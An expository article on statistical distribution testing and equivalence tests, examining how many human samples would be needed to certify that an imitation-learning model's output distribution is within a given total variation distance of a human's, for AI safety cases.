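# Testing whether two distributions are close, and what it takes to certify that a model matches a human

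## What is being compared and what a certificate claims

Distribution testing is the study of what can be learned about an unknown probability distribution from a limited number of samples. The field lies between statistics and theoretical computer science, and much of it concerns how to decide whether two distributions are the same or clearly different. This problem arises in artificial intelligence when a developer trains a model, called an imitator, to imitate people. The imitator should produce every possible output with the same probability as the person or population it copies. Those target probabilities are called the human distribution.

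Safety researchers are interested in closeness to the human distribution because of an argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that indistinguishability from humans is a safe target for training, and they expect advanced imitators to imitate well.

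Much depends on that expectation, so anyone writing a safety case (a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to run) would want evidence that the specific imitator about to go into use is close to the people it copies. A certificate would supply that evidence. It is a statement that the distance between the two distributions is below a stated number ε, reached by a procedure with a proven limit on how often it passes a model that is farther away.

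### A distance between two distributions

Suppose an office clerk gets an email asking for a payment to an unfamiliar account, and only four replies are possible. A developer has trained a model on the clerk's old correspondence. With invented numbers, the two distributions might look like this:

| Reply | Clerk | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the invoice | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
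| Pass it to a manager | 0.25 | 0.27 | +0.02 |
| Refuse | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Pay at once | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 |

The total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here TV is ½ × (0.05 + 0.02 + 0 + 0.03) = 0.05. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no output in common.

TV has a second, equivalent definition, which is the one that matters for safety. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, where an event is any set of outputs. In the table, the difference is largest for the set of replies that the model gives more often than the clerk, which are passing the email to a manager and paying at once. Together they have probability 0.31 under the model and 0.26 under the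 clerk, a gap of 0.05. Adding "refuse" to the set leaves the gap unchanged, and adding "ask for the invoice" shrinks it. The two definitions agree because each column sums to 1, so the model's total excess over the clerk equals its total shortfall, and each is half of the total absolute difference.

### Why closeness is attractive as a safety claim

It follows at once that if the TV between model and human is at most ε, then for every event B

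P(B under the model) ≤ P(B under the human) + ε.

Nobody has to list the dangerous outputs in advance. B could be "the reply contains a working cyberattack" or "the reply would talk its reader into sending money", and the bound holds even if no one can reliably tell which replies belong to B. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that a bound on TV also limits how much two models' results can differ on any test used to tell them apart, including their average scores on a fixed evaluation. In the clerk's case, no judge who sees one reply, equally likely to come from either source, can guess the source correctly more than 52.5% of the time.

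The bound extends from outputs to their consequences, as long as the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, call this condition fairness. They say the purpose of imitation is for events to unfold much as they would have if the human had been acting all along.

The inequality guarantees only that the model's probability of an event is at most ε above the human's, so an imitator of a reckless clerk may be just as reckless. It also bounds the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. In the table, the model pays at once four times as often as the clerk, yet the TV is 0.05. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, but TV barely distinguishes them because both are rises of about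 one percentage point. A certificate at ε = 0.05 is compatible with a 5% chance of a disaster that no clerk would cause, and someone who can accept only a one-in-a-million increase needs an ε of one in a million.

It also matters whether one output means a single reply, a whole conversation or a year of work. If the TV is at most ε at each step, whatever came before, the TV between complete sequences of L steps can still be as large as 1 − (1 − ε)^L, which is 64% for twenty replies at ε = 0.05. Differences in cost can also accumulate. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022), if the TV between imitator and demonstrator is at most ε, their expected total costs over T steps differ by at most 2εT times the largest cost of one step.

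If the emails arrive at random from a fixed mix, the TV over pairs of email and reply is the average of the TVs for the separate emails. A model that behaves nothing like the clerk in 1% of cases, and matches the clerk perfectly in the rest, has an average TV of 0.01. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which two served models are equivalent only if their responses have the same distribution for every prompt. That standard is better for safety, but no one can check every prompt by sampling. A usable certificate therefore has to name the people, the situations and the unit of output that it covers.

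### Three questions a tester may ask

Researchers have turned the question "are these two distributions close?" into three precise problems. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, state them in a general form that covers many notions of distance. For TV distance, the three problems are as follows.

In identity testing, the tester has a full description of one distribution, Q, and samples from an unknown one, P. The tester must accept if P equals Q and reject if the total variation distance between them is at least ε.

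Closeness testing, which some papers call equivalence testing, involves the same decision, but both distributions are unknown and the tester has samples from each.

Tolerant testing relaxes the requirement that the two distributions be equal. The tester must accept if the TV distance is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂, where 0 < ε₁ < ε₂. Tolerance can be combined with either type of access, giving tolerant identity testing and tolerant closeness testing.

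All three leave a gap between the distributions that the tester must accept and those it must reject. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that this gap is unavoidable because no finite set of samples can reveal arbitrarily small deviations. Canonne notes that any answer is valid for distributions in the gap. An identity tester with ε = 0.05 may therefore reject an excellent model every time and still meet its specification. For example, a model at a TV of 0.005 from its human falls in the gap because it is close to the human but not exactly equal.

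No trained model will match a person exactly. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) make the general point that testing for exact equality is unrealistic, since models are misspecified, measurements are imprecise and datasets are contaminated. A developer would want to answer the tolerant question, which asks whether the model is close enough to the person, but this is harder than testing for an exact match.

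### Two errors, and the samples needed to avoid them

A tester can reject a good model or pass a bad one. Passing a model whose distance from the human distribution is at least ε is false certification. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) uses the standard terms for the two corresponding requirements. Completeness means accepting when the distributions are equal, and soundness means rejecting when they are at least ε apart. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the maximum probability of each error.

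For safety, false certification is a much worse error than rejecting a good model, because it puts an unsafe system into use, while rejecting a good model wastes money and time. A certificate depends only on soundness, but completeness still matters because a procedure that rejected every model would be perfectly sound and also useless.

The error rates depend on the sample size, m. Suppose a tester knows that the clerk pays at once 1% of the time and wants to know whether the model does so 1% or 4% of the time. The tester draws 20 replies from the model and rejects it if any of them is a payment. A model that matches the clerk fails this test 18% of the time, while a model that pays at once 4% of the time fails it only 56% of the time. The second figure is the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the tester instead draws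 500 replies and rejects the model for eleven or more payments, both error rates fall to about 1%.

Twenty replies without a payment are poor evidence that the model is safe, since the worse model produces such a run 44% of the time. Equivalence tests deal with this by assuming that the two distributions differ unless the data show that they are close.

The example is also easier than the real task, because the tester knew which reply to watch. A tester who does not know where the difference lies has to consider every possible event, and the number of samples needed then depends on N, the number of possible outputs. For text, N is enormous. Price and colleagues mention a model whose makers recommend choosing each token (a word or a piece of one) from the 20 most likely. With K = 20 options at each of L = 100 steps, N is about 10 to the power 130.

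A problem's sample complexity is the number of samples that is both necessary and sufficient to solve it. Theorists often state it for an error probability of 1/3, mostly for convenience. Daskalakis and colleagues describe the standard way to reduce this error, which is to repeat the test on fresh samples and take the majority verdict. By Hoeffding's inequality, 83 repetitions bring an error of 1/3 below 1%, and 125 bring it below 0.1%. The number of samples needed depends more on how small a difference the test must detect and how many outputs are possible than on the confidence required.

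### Other measures of distance

Three more measures appear in the literature. For distributions P and Q:

- The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities when the outputs come from P.
- The Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²), compares the square roots of the probabilities and, like TV, lies between 0 and 1.
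- The chi-squared divergence, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), divides each squared difference by the probability under Q, so differences on rare outputs weigh heavily.

Daskalakis and colleagues state that TV is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance, which is at most the square root of the KL divergence, which is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With the model as P and the clerk as Q, these four quantities are, in order, 0.05, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.31. Paying at once accounts for 94% of the chi-squared divergence but 30% of the TV.

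A small KL or chi-squared divergence is thus a stronger claim than a small TV, and a more useful one for rare disasters. If the clerk would never pay at once and the model sometimes does, both divergences are infinite. But that sensitivity makes KL very hard to certify. Price and colleagues observe that a tester cannot in general estimate it to a given precision from samples, because the tester would first have to find every output that either distribution can produce. Even a harmless change, such as letting one copy of a model choose among the 30 most likely tokens and another among the 20 most likely, can make KL infinite, while TV remains between 0 and 1. Most theorems about testing use TV for the harder half of the problem, recognising distributions that are far apart.

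Some papers state their results in TV and others in ℓ1 distance, which is the same sum without the ½, so an ℓ1 distance of 0.10 is a TV of 0.05. Canonne and colleagues define their problems in ℓ1, while Daskalakis and colleagues work in TV. When later sections compare the resources that tests need, they ignore constant factors, including this factor of two.

### What a tester can get from a model and from a person

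A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. A tester can draw as many tokens as the computing budget allows, and can often read the probabilities directly, usually as logarithms. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that requesting one token with its log probabilities every hour for a year costs about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rates.

Outsiders do not always get this access. Anyone can obtain all the probabilities from a model with downloadable weights, but when Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned any, and those gave between 5 and 20 per token. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never offered log probabilities to outside developers, OpenAI stopped with its GPT-5 models, and Google gave the top 20. Google has since stopped returning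 them for its 3.X models, as confirmed in a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Even when probabilities are available, they can differ slightly between identical requests. A developer who holds the weights, and who would normally write the safety case, has to deal only with this variation.

People cannot state the probabilities behind their choices. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients, varies the choice from night to night, and could not write down the probabilities involved. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) faced the same problem, because no one can quickly state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. The experimenters instead had 54 participants play a game in which they compared pairs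 of candidate tokens, and made their estimate from 1,640 comparisons. This required assuming that all humans share one distribution, an assumption that a certificate should not depend on.

The more direct method is to ask many people and count their answers. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) estimates human distributions this way and measures a model's TV from them. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) uses a larger collection of more than 300,000 one-word answers, with at least 100 people answering for each of 3,085 English sentence beginnings. Even so, a word that 1% of people would write has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 answers. The counts also describe a population, not one person. To estimate one person's distribution, an experimenter would have to ask that person the same question many times, and remembering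 earlier answers could influence later ones.

Comparing a model with people reverses the usual roles in identity testing. A textbook identity test uses samples to check an unknown distribution against a known standard. Here the human distribution is the standard, but the tester can only sample from it, while the model's probabilities can be known almost completely. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the problem becomes closeness testing, though samples from the model are still very easy to get. In both cases, human answers are the scarce samples.

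## Equivalence tests: why finding no difference does not show closeness

The usual way to compare two sources is to assume that they are the same and look for evidence that they differ. For example, the clerk from the payment emails asks for the invoice 60% of the time. A statistician checking a model against the clerk would start from the null hypothesis that the model asks at the same rate, and would reject it only if the model's replies showed a gap so large that equal rates would produce it less than 5% of the time. This is a sensible way to show that two sources differ, but a poor way to show that they are close, because a model passes whenever there is too little data to reveal its flaws.

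Suppose that a gap of up to five percentage points would be harmless. One model asks for the invoice 50% of the time, which is too far off, and another asks 59% of the time, which is fine. Their chances of passing an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level are as follows:

| Replies drawn from the model | Bad model (50%) passes | Good model (59%) passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 96% |
| 100 | 46% | 94% |
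| 500 | under 1% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% |

A developer who wanted the bad model to pass would collect only 20 replies. With 100,000 replies the good model fails every time, because the test can then detect a difference too small to matter. The verdicts are about right at 500 replies, but only because that number happens to suit these two models.

In *Seeking evidence of absence*, Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) compare treating a passed test as proof of soundness to reading a court's "not guilty" as "innocent". The prosecution carries the burden of proof, so weak evidence leads to an acquittal whatever the defendant did. A test with 75% power misses a real problem 25% of the time, so taking a pass as proof means accepting a 25% rate of false reassurance. Lowering that rate to 5% would require 95% power, but the usual target is only 70–80%. This mistake is widespread.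 Among the tests the paper lists, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, had the most Google Scholar results for 2013–17, about 27,500.

Economists have measured how much this can bias results. To estimate a policy's effect, they often compare the change in a group that the policy affected with the change in a group that it did not, assuming that the two would otherwise have changed in parallel. They check this assumption by testing whether the groups' trends differed before the policy. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reports simulations by Roth, modelled on papers from three leading economics journals. In these simulations, differences in trend that the usual tests would detect only half the time often biased the results by as much as the estimated effect.

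Keeping only the results that pass the test makes this worse. In simulations with samples of 1,000, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that the test detected a small difference in trend 63% of the time. In the runs that passed, chance had masked the difference, and the same chance errors also distorted the estimate of the policy's effect. A developer who tested many versions of a model and kept those that passed would similarly be selecting for lucky samples.

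Passing a no-difference test is good evidence of closeness only if someone has proved that the test has high power against every distribution at distance ε or more. Without such a proof, it is safer to make "the distance is at least ε" the null hypothesis and to conclude that the distributions are close only if the test rejects it.

### Schuirmann's comparison of two procedures

Drug regulators faced this problem decades ago. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing drug has to show that its version delivers about the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood. For years the standard analysis was a modified test of no difference. Schuirmann (1987), who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, calls it the power approach in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*.

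The power approach has two conditions. First, the difference between the two averages must not be statistically significant when tested at the 5% level. Second, the test's estimated power to detect a difference equal to the equivalence margin, the largest difference agreed to be harmless, must be at least 80%. The second condition is meant to stop companies from passing with tiny studies.

Schuirmann's objection is that this is still a test of the wrong hypothesis. Let μ_T be the true average for the new version, μ_R the true average for the reference drug, and θ₁ and θ₂ the lower and upper margins. The question is which of these two interval hypotheses is true:

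H₀: μ_T − μ_R ≤ θ₁ or μ_T − μ_R ≥ θ₂ (not equivalent)

H₁: θ₁ < μ_T − μ_R < θ₂ (equivalent)

The starting assumption is now that the drugs differ by at least the margin, and the company has to produce enough evidence to reject it. If it cannot, the study has failed to show that the drugs are equivalent, but it has not shown that they are different. A larger study might still show equivalence.

The two one-sided tests procedure splits H₀ into its two halves and tests each at level α. If D is the observed difference, SE its standard error (a measure of how much D varies by chance) and t the usual critical value for a one-sided test, equivalence requires both

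(D − θ₁)/SE ≥ t and (θ₂ − D)/SE ≥ t.

The observed difference must be well above the lower margin and well below the upper one. Equivalently, the drugs pass if the 1 − 2α confidence interval for the difference (a 90% interval when α = 0.05) lies entirely between the margins.

Two tests at 5% each, or a 90% interval, give an overall error of only 5% because both tests have to succeed to show equivalence. Running several tests normally raises the chance of a false positive because any one of them can produce it. In an equivalence test, if the true difference is above the upper margin, a false positive requires a false result from the test against that margin, which happens at most 5% of the time whatever the other test does. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts it with union–intersection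 tests, in which each component must run at a level below α to keep the overall error at α.

Schuirmann's example shows how badly the power approach can perform. The margins are −20 and +20, the observed difference is 10, and the study has 10 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information about the noise).

| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
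|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.9 to 20.9 | Equivalent | Not shown |
| 2 | 6.4 to 13.6 | Not shown | Equivalent |

Under the power approach, a company can turn a pass into a fail by improving its measurements. At a standard error of 6, a difference of 10 is not significant and the estimated power just clears 80%, so the drugs pass. At a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant and the drugs fail, even though the better data leave almost no doubt that the true difference is well inside the margins. Under the two one-sided tests, the drugs fail in the first case and pass in the second.

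Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach declares two drugs equivalent when their true difference lies exactly at the margin. This error rate depends on the noise. Its maximum is 0.060 with 10 degrees of freedom, 0.096 with 40 and 0.119 with 100, and it tends to 0.20 as the degrees of freedom increase. The limit is 0.20 because the approach requires 80% power, and a study with exactly that power misses the difference 20% of the time. Smaller studies have a lower maximum because their estimates of the noise fluctuate, and many fail the power requirement by chance. Schuirmann notes that many users thought the error rate was 0.05, the level of the significance test, and others thought it was 0.20, but neither figure is right for an ordinary study.

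In very precise studies, the power approach has an error rate near zero at the margin, but it also rejects acceptable drugs. When the interval between the margins is 16 standard errors wide and there are 40 degrees of freedom, it passes identical drugs 95% of the time but almost never passes drugs that differ by 60% of the margin. The two one-sided tests pass drugs with that difference about 93% of the time.

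In one of Schuirmann's cases, with 40 degrees of freedom and noise at the level where the power approach's error rate peaks, the power approach is more likely than the two one-sided tests at 5% to pass drugs whose difference is near the edge of the permitted range. This advantage comes from its higher error rate, which is 9.6%. When Schuirmann ran the two one-sided tests at 9.5%, they did as well as the power approach or better everywhere inside the margins.

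The clerk's case shows the same improvement. With a margin of five percentage points, the bad model almost never passes the two one-sided tests at any of the sample sizes in the first table. The good model cannot pass with 20 or 100 replies, passes 43% of the time with 500, and nearly always passes with 10,000. More data can now only help a good model, so a developer who is confident in the model has a reason to collect more.

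### From drugs to models

*Model validation using equivalence tests* (Robinson and Froese, 2004) applied this idea to checking scientific models. Modellers had been testing the null hypothesis that predictions and measurements did not differ, so a model was more likely to pass if the test had little power. Robinson and Froese instead used the null hypothesis that the model was unacceptable, which they said would "flip the burden of proof back onto the model". They demonstrated the method with a forest growth model and a large database of field measurements. Researchers have since used equivalence tests to compare language models' answers with people's.

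A model can fail such a test, which is some reassurance that the test is not too easy to pass. *A validation and evaluation of the Prognosis individual-tree basal area increment model* (Froese and Robinson, 2007) applied equivalence tests to another forest model, using independent data from the whole region where foresters normally applied it. The tests did not validate the model as a predictive tool, but they usually validated its structure as a theory. Whether a model is "validated" therefore depends on its intended use and the criteria for that use.

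These early tests mostly compared averages, and a model can get an average right while getting every individual case wrong. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (2005) extended the method to also check individual predictions against individual observations, but this still doesn't compare distributions. Suppose a person writes emails of 50 and 150 words equally often, and a model always writes emails of 100 words. Their average lengths are the same, but they have no email in common, so their TV is 1.

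### Are the tests too weak?

Statisticians have long criticized the two one-sided tests. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, show that the procedure is biased, meaning that some truly equivalent drugs are less likely to pass than the 5% allowed for drugs right at the margin. With enough noise, even two identical drugs have almost no chance of passing. Brown and colleagues constructed an unbiased test with the same 5% limit on false passes and more power everywhere. When the standard deviation of the estimated difference was 0.55 times the margin, identical drugs were almost twice as likely to pass the new test as the old one.

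The unbiased test gets its extra power because it can declare equivalence however noisy the data are. Perlman and Wu (1999) satirize this in a fable in *The Emperor's New Tests*, where the margin is 1, the estimated difference is 0 and the estimated variance is ten billion. No one could tell from such data whether the true difference was 1 or −1, yet under the unbiased test they count as strong evidence that it lies in between. Perlman and Wu conclude that unbiasedness and greater power are the wrong standards for this problem.

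Schuirmann had raised a similar complaint about a rival procedure by Hauck and Anderson, which calculated its p-value as the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. A study with p-values of 0.44 for one margin and 0.40 for the other would fail both one-sided tests, but it would pass Hauck and Anderson's procedure because the difference, 0.04, is below the 0.05 threshold.

Brown and colleagues knew of this objection but were not persuaded, because they had looked for a fundamental reason why a test should never pass very noisy data and found none. For readers who disliked this feature, they offered a version that excludes the noisiest cases and keeps most of the gain. They also cite Munk's result that any test that never passes sufficiently noisy data must lose its power as the noise increases, which makes it biased.

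That drawback is acceptable for a safety certificate. A developer should not be able to certify an imitator from a sample that could not have revealed a dangerous one, even if the long-run error rate stays at 5%. The drawback is also small in practice, since Brown and colleagues found that the improvement is negligible once a study has more than 80% power. A developer whose study has too little power can run a larger one.

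Bilinski and Hatfield make the more practical objection that a large enough study is often infeasible. If a study has 75% power to detect an effect of a certain size, an equivalence-type test on the same amount of data, with its margin set at that size, has about a 75% chance of ruling out a violation that large when there is none. Halving the margin lowers the chance to 31%. With the original margin, but a true violation half as large as the margin, the chance is 25%. In one of their simulations, tightening the threshold to a fifth of its original value cut the chance of passing from 88% to 12%, even though there was no violation.

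Bilinski and Hatfield suggest that researchers might accept a looser error rate, even 25%, or drop the test and report how the conclusions would change under various violations of the assumption. Both can be reasonable when an economist would otherwise leave the assumption unexamined. A 25% chance of false certification would be much harder to defend for a system that might do serious harm. Their figures are better read as a measure of how little the data can show. An ordinary test on the same data would pass more models without providing any more information about them.

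### Who sets the margin?

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. Schuirmann says that experts in the field must set it, not the statistician. Brown and colleagues report that drug regulators in the United States and Europe settled on a ratio of averages between 0.8 and 1.25. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) lists three ways to choose a margin: a theoretical prediction, a cost-benefit analysis, or a discussion among experts about which effects are too small to matter.

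For some quantities, none of these methods works. Bilinski and Hatfield point out that many test statistics have no natural connection to the researcher's question, so nobody can say how large a value would be harmful. They suggest reporting the smallest violation that the data can rule out, which is the upper end of a one-sided confidence interval, so that readers can apply their own margins. An imitator's developer could likewise publish an upper confidence limit on the distance from the human distribution, and a regulator with a stricter standard would not need a new test.

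Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, goes further and argues that significance tests are the wrong tool. Whether to approve a drug is a decision, so the analyst should state the loss from each possible mistake and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Lindley shows that this can give seriously different results from the usual tests. The argument applies well to deploying a model, since approving a dangerous imitator does far more harm than delaying a safe one. But the method needs agreed losses and agreed probabilities for the true distance. A developer and a sceptical regulator may agree on neither, whereas a limit on the probability of false certification holds whichever of them is right.

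A margin is easier to choose for TV than for most of the quantities Bilinski and Hatfield had in mind. TV limits the extra risk of any event, so the margin can be set directly from the extra risk someone is willing to accept.

### How the sample grows as the margin shrinks

The simplest case is a single average. Suppose a tester has m human answers with standard deviation σ and wants to show that their true mean is within Δ of the model's mean, which the tester can compute exactly. Measure everything from the model's mean, so that the target is 0, and let X̄ be the average of the human answers. With a reasonably large sample, X̄ has approximately a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√m. The two one-sided tests both succeed when

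|X̄| ≤ Δ − z₁₋α σ/√m,

where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. If the human and the model have exactly the same mean, the probability of this is

power = 2Φ(Δ√m/σ − z₁₋α) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. Bilinski and Hatfield derive a formula of the same shape, with a stricter level of α/2 for each test. Setting the power equal to 1 − β and solving for m gives

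m = σ² (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² / Δ².

For α = 0.05 and 80% power, the squared term is (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.56. If the quantity is the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as whether the clerk asks for the invoice, σ is at most ½, so m is at most 2.14/Δ².

A planner should also allow for some true difference d. Nearly all the risk of failing then comes from the nearer margin, so the required sample size becomes approximately σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)²/(Δ − |d|)². The table gives both versions for σ = ½.

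| Margin Δ | Human answers needed if the means are equal | If they differ by half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 215 | 619 |
| 0.05 | 857 | 2,474 |
| 0.01 | 21,410 | 61,826 |
| 0.001 | 2.14 million | 6.18 million |

Cutting the margin to a tenth multiplies the required sample by a hundred. Testing a model whose true difference is half the margin takes almost three times as many answers as testing one with no difference. If the tester can only sample from the model and takes equal numbers from each source, the noise variance doubles, and so does the number of human answers needed. Drawing far more samples from the model brings that number back down to nearly the figures in the table.

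All this is needed to check a single event that the tester chose in advance, while TV covers every event at once. Equivalence tests can be extended to TV in a crude way. If the TV between two distributions over N outputs is at least ε, then at least one output's probability must differ by 2ε/N or more. A tester can therefore run an equivalence test on every output with margin 2ε/N and certify the model only if all N tests succeed. The chance of false certification stays below α however many tests there are, for the same reason that the two one-sided tests needed no correction.

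The drawback is the size of the margins. For a distribution that spreads its probability evenly, σ² for each output is about 1/N, and the formula gives at least 2.14N/ε² human answers. More are needed because a good model has to pass all N tests at once. At ε = 0.05 that means more than 856 answers for every possible output, which is feasible when the outputs are four possible replies to an email but infeasible for text.

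### Testing whole distributions with kernels

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, compare whole distributions without going through the outputs one at a time. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at least a margin θ. They distinguish this from robust testing, which also ignores small differences but takes closeness as its null hypothesis. Too little data therefore still makes a model more likely to pass a robust test.

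Their distances depend on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two outputs are. A common choice for numerical data is 1 when x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If X and X′ are independent draws from the human distribution Q, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the model P, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD is given by

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

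Each of the first two terms is the average similarity between two outputs from the same source, and the last term subtracts the similarity between outputs from different sources. If the two sources have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. For a large class of kernels, including the most popular ones, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. A tester can estimate the MMD from samples of both distributions.

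The kernel Stein discrepancy, or KSD, needs samples only from the human. For the model it uses the score, which is the gradient of the log of the model's probability density. The score is used to build a family of functions that each average to zero under the model. The KSD is the largest average under the human distribution among functions in this family up to a fixed size. This seems to fit the imitation problem well, but Liu and Gandy's version requires a smooth density over real vectors. One can't take a gradient with respect to words, so a tester comparing texts would probably have to convert them to vectors and use the MMD.

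For each discrepancy, Liu and Gandy give a normal test and a bootstrap test. The normal test, which generalises earlier work by Chen and colleagues, takes the squared discrepancy between the samples, subtracts θ², divides by an estimate of the standard error and passes the model if the result is far enough below zero. This relies on the estimated squared discrepancy having a bell-shaped distribution, which it does in large samples when the two distributions differ, but not when they are equal. If θ is small, a model right at the margin is close to the equal case, and the normal approximation breaks down. The usual estimate of the standard error can also be too small. Both problems raise the rate of false passes above the stated 5%.

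The bootstrap test avoids the approximation by means of the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. With the MMD and a model that the tester knows exactly, it reads

distance(human, model) ≤ distance(human, sample) + distance(sample, model).

The tester can calculate the last term. The term before it is the sampling error, the distance between the human distribution and the answers the tester collected. To estimate how large it might be, the tester repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the collected answers, with replacement, and measures how far each one is from the original set. Let γ be the 95th percentile of these distances. The model passes if its distance from the collected answers is less than θ − γ.

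Suppose the true distance is θ or more. The model can pass only if the sampling error is larger than γ, which happens about 5% of the time. This holds for every model beyond the margin, so the tester doesn't need to work out which bad model would be hardest to catch. Liu and Gandy prove a similar inequality for the KSD. If the tester also has only a sample from the model, they must add two sampling errors, which makes the test more conservative.

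Each simulated experiment was run 100 times. In the simplest, both distributions were bell curves of the same width with different centres. When the true KSD was exactly at the margin, the normal test declared the distributions close too often, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap test kept this error rate within the 5% limit but had less power. The power of both tests rose towards 1 as the sample grew.

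A harder experiment used 500 samples from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network model, with 50 visible variables. Both tests controlled their error rates. Another experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and compared a reference distribution of 1s with mixtures of 1s and some 3s. The normal test again passed too many mixtures that should have failed, while the bootstrap test kept its error rate within the limit and nearly always passed a perfect match.

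Liu and Gandy also propose a way to choose θ from the data. Someone who wants distributions within θ′ of each other to pass with probability at least 1 − β can set θ = θ′ + γ₁₋α + γ₁₋β, where the γ terms are the corresponding percentiles of the sampling error. With θ′ = 0 and β = 0.2, a perfect model passes at least 80% of the time. In the simulations, this rule achieved the intended power and often exceeded it.

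This rule is backwards for a safety certificate. Sampling error is larger in smaller samples, so the developer who collected the fewest human answers gets the widest margin. The margin depends on how small a difference the data can detect, which is unrelated to how large a difference is harmless. The rule would be useful for planning, because a developer could increase the intended sample size until the predicted θ fell below a margin fixed on safety grounds. Liu and Gandy themselves say that margins chosen in this way need a more intuitive interpretation.

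The theorems behind the tests also describe only what happens to any fixed pair of distributions as the sample grows without end. A certificate needs a sample size at which the 5% limit holds for every bad model, and the theorems do not give one. For the MMD, such a sample size is easy to find. If k never exceeds 1, a standard concentration inequality shows that the distance between any distribution and a sample of m draws from it is below 3.45/√m with probability at least 95%. About 4,800 human answers are then enough to bring the sampling error below 0.05, regardless of the number of possible outputs, N.

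### Why a small kernel discrepancy can hide a large TV

This is possible because the MMD is a much weaker measure than TV. Suppose the clerk always pays into an account whose number ends in 4471 and the model always pays into one ending in 4417. If the kernel measures similarity by the wording of the message, the two payments will count as almost the same, and the MMD will be close to zero. But the TV is 1, because the clerk and the model never pay into the same account, and all the model's payments go to the wrong person.

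Suppose the human always produces 0 and the model always produces h. Let the kernel be exp(−(x − y)²/2λ²), where λ sets how far apart two numbers must be to count as different. Then MMD² = 2 − 2 exp(−h²/2λ²), and for small h the MMD is approximately h/λ. If h is a thousandth of λ, the MMD is about 0.001, but the TV is still 1.

A stricter kernel does not solve the problem. One such kernel equals 1 when two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, so outputs that differ by a single digit count as completely different. With this kernel, the squared MMD is Σ(P(x) − Q(x))². If the human uses all N outputs equally often and the model uses only half of them, again equally often, the TV is ½ but the MMD is 1/√N. For a million possible outputs, the MMD is 0.001.

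If k never exceeds 1, the MMD is at most twice the TV, so a large MMD proves that the model is far from the human. With the strict kernel, the TV is also at most ½√N times the MMD, so a small enough MMD proves that the model is close. To certify a TV below 0.05 over a million outputs this way, a tester would have to show that the MMD is below 0.0001. By the bound on sampling error, this would take more than a billion human answers.

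## Theorems on exact equality: one unknown distribution versus two

Testing for a TV of 0.05 over a million possible outputs takes far fewer than a billion human answers. The best testers need a few hundred thousand, ignoring constant factors. Like ordinary significance tests, they start by assuming the two distributions are equal, but they are also proven to have high power, so a pass is real evidence that the distributions are close. The proofs guarantee a pass only when the distributions match exactly, and a tester that tolerates small differences needs many more answers.

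### Evidence from repeated outcomes

One way to compare two distributions is to learn both and compute the difference between them. Learning an arbitrary distribution over N outcomes to within ε takes about N/ε² samples, because every outcome's probability has to be estimated. Testers avoid most of this sampling by looking at how often outcomes repeat.

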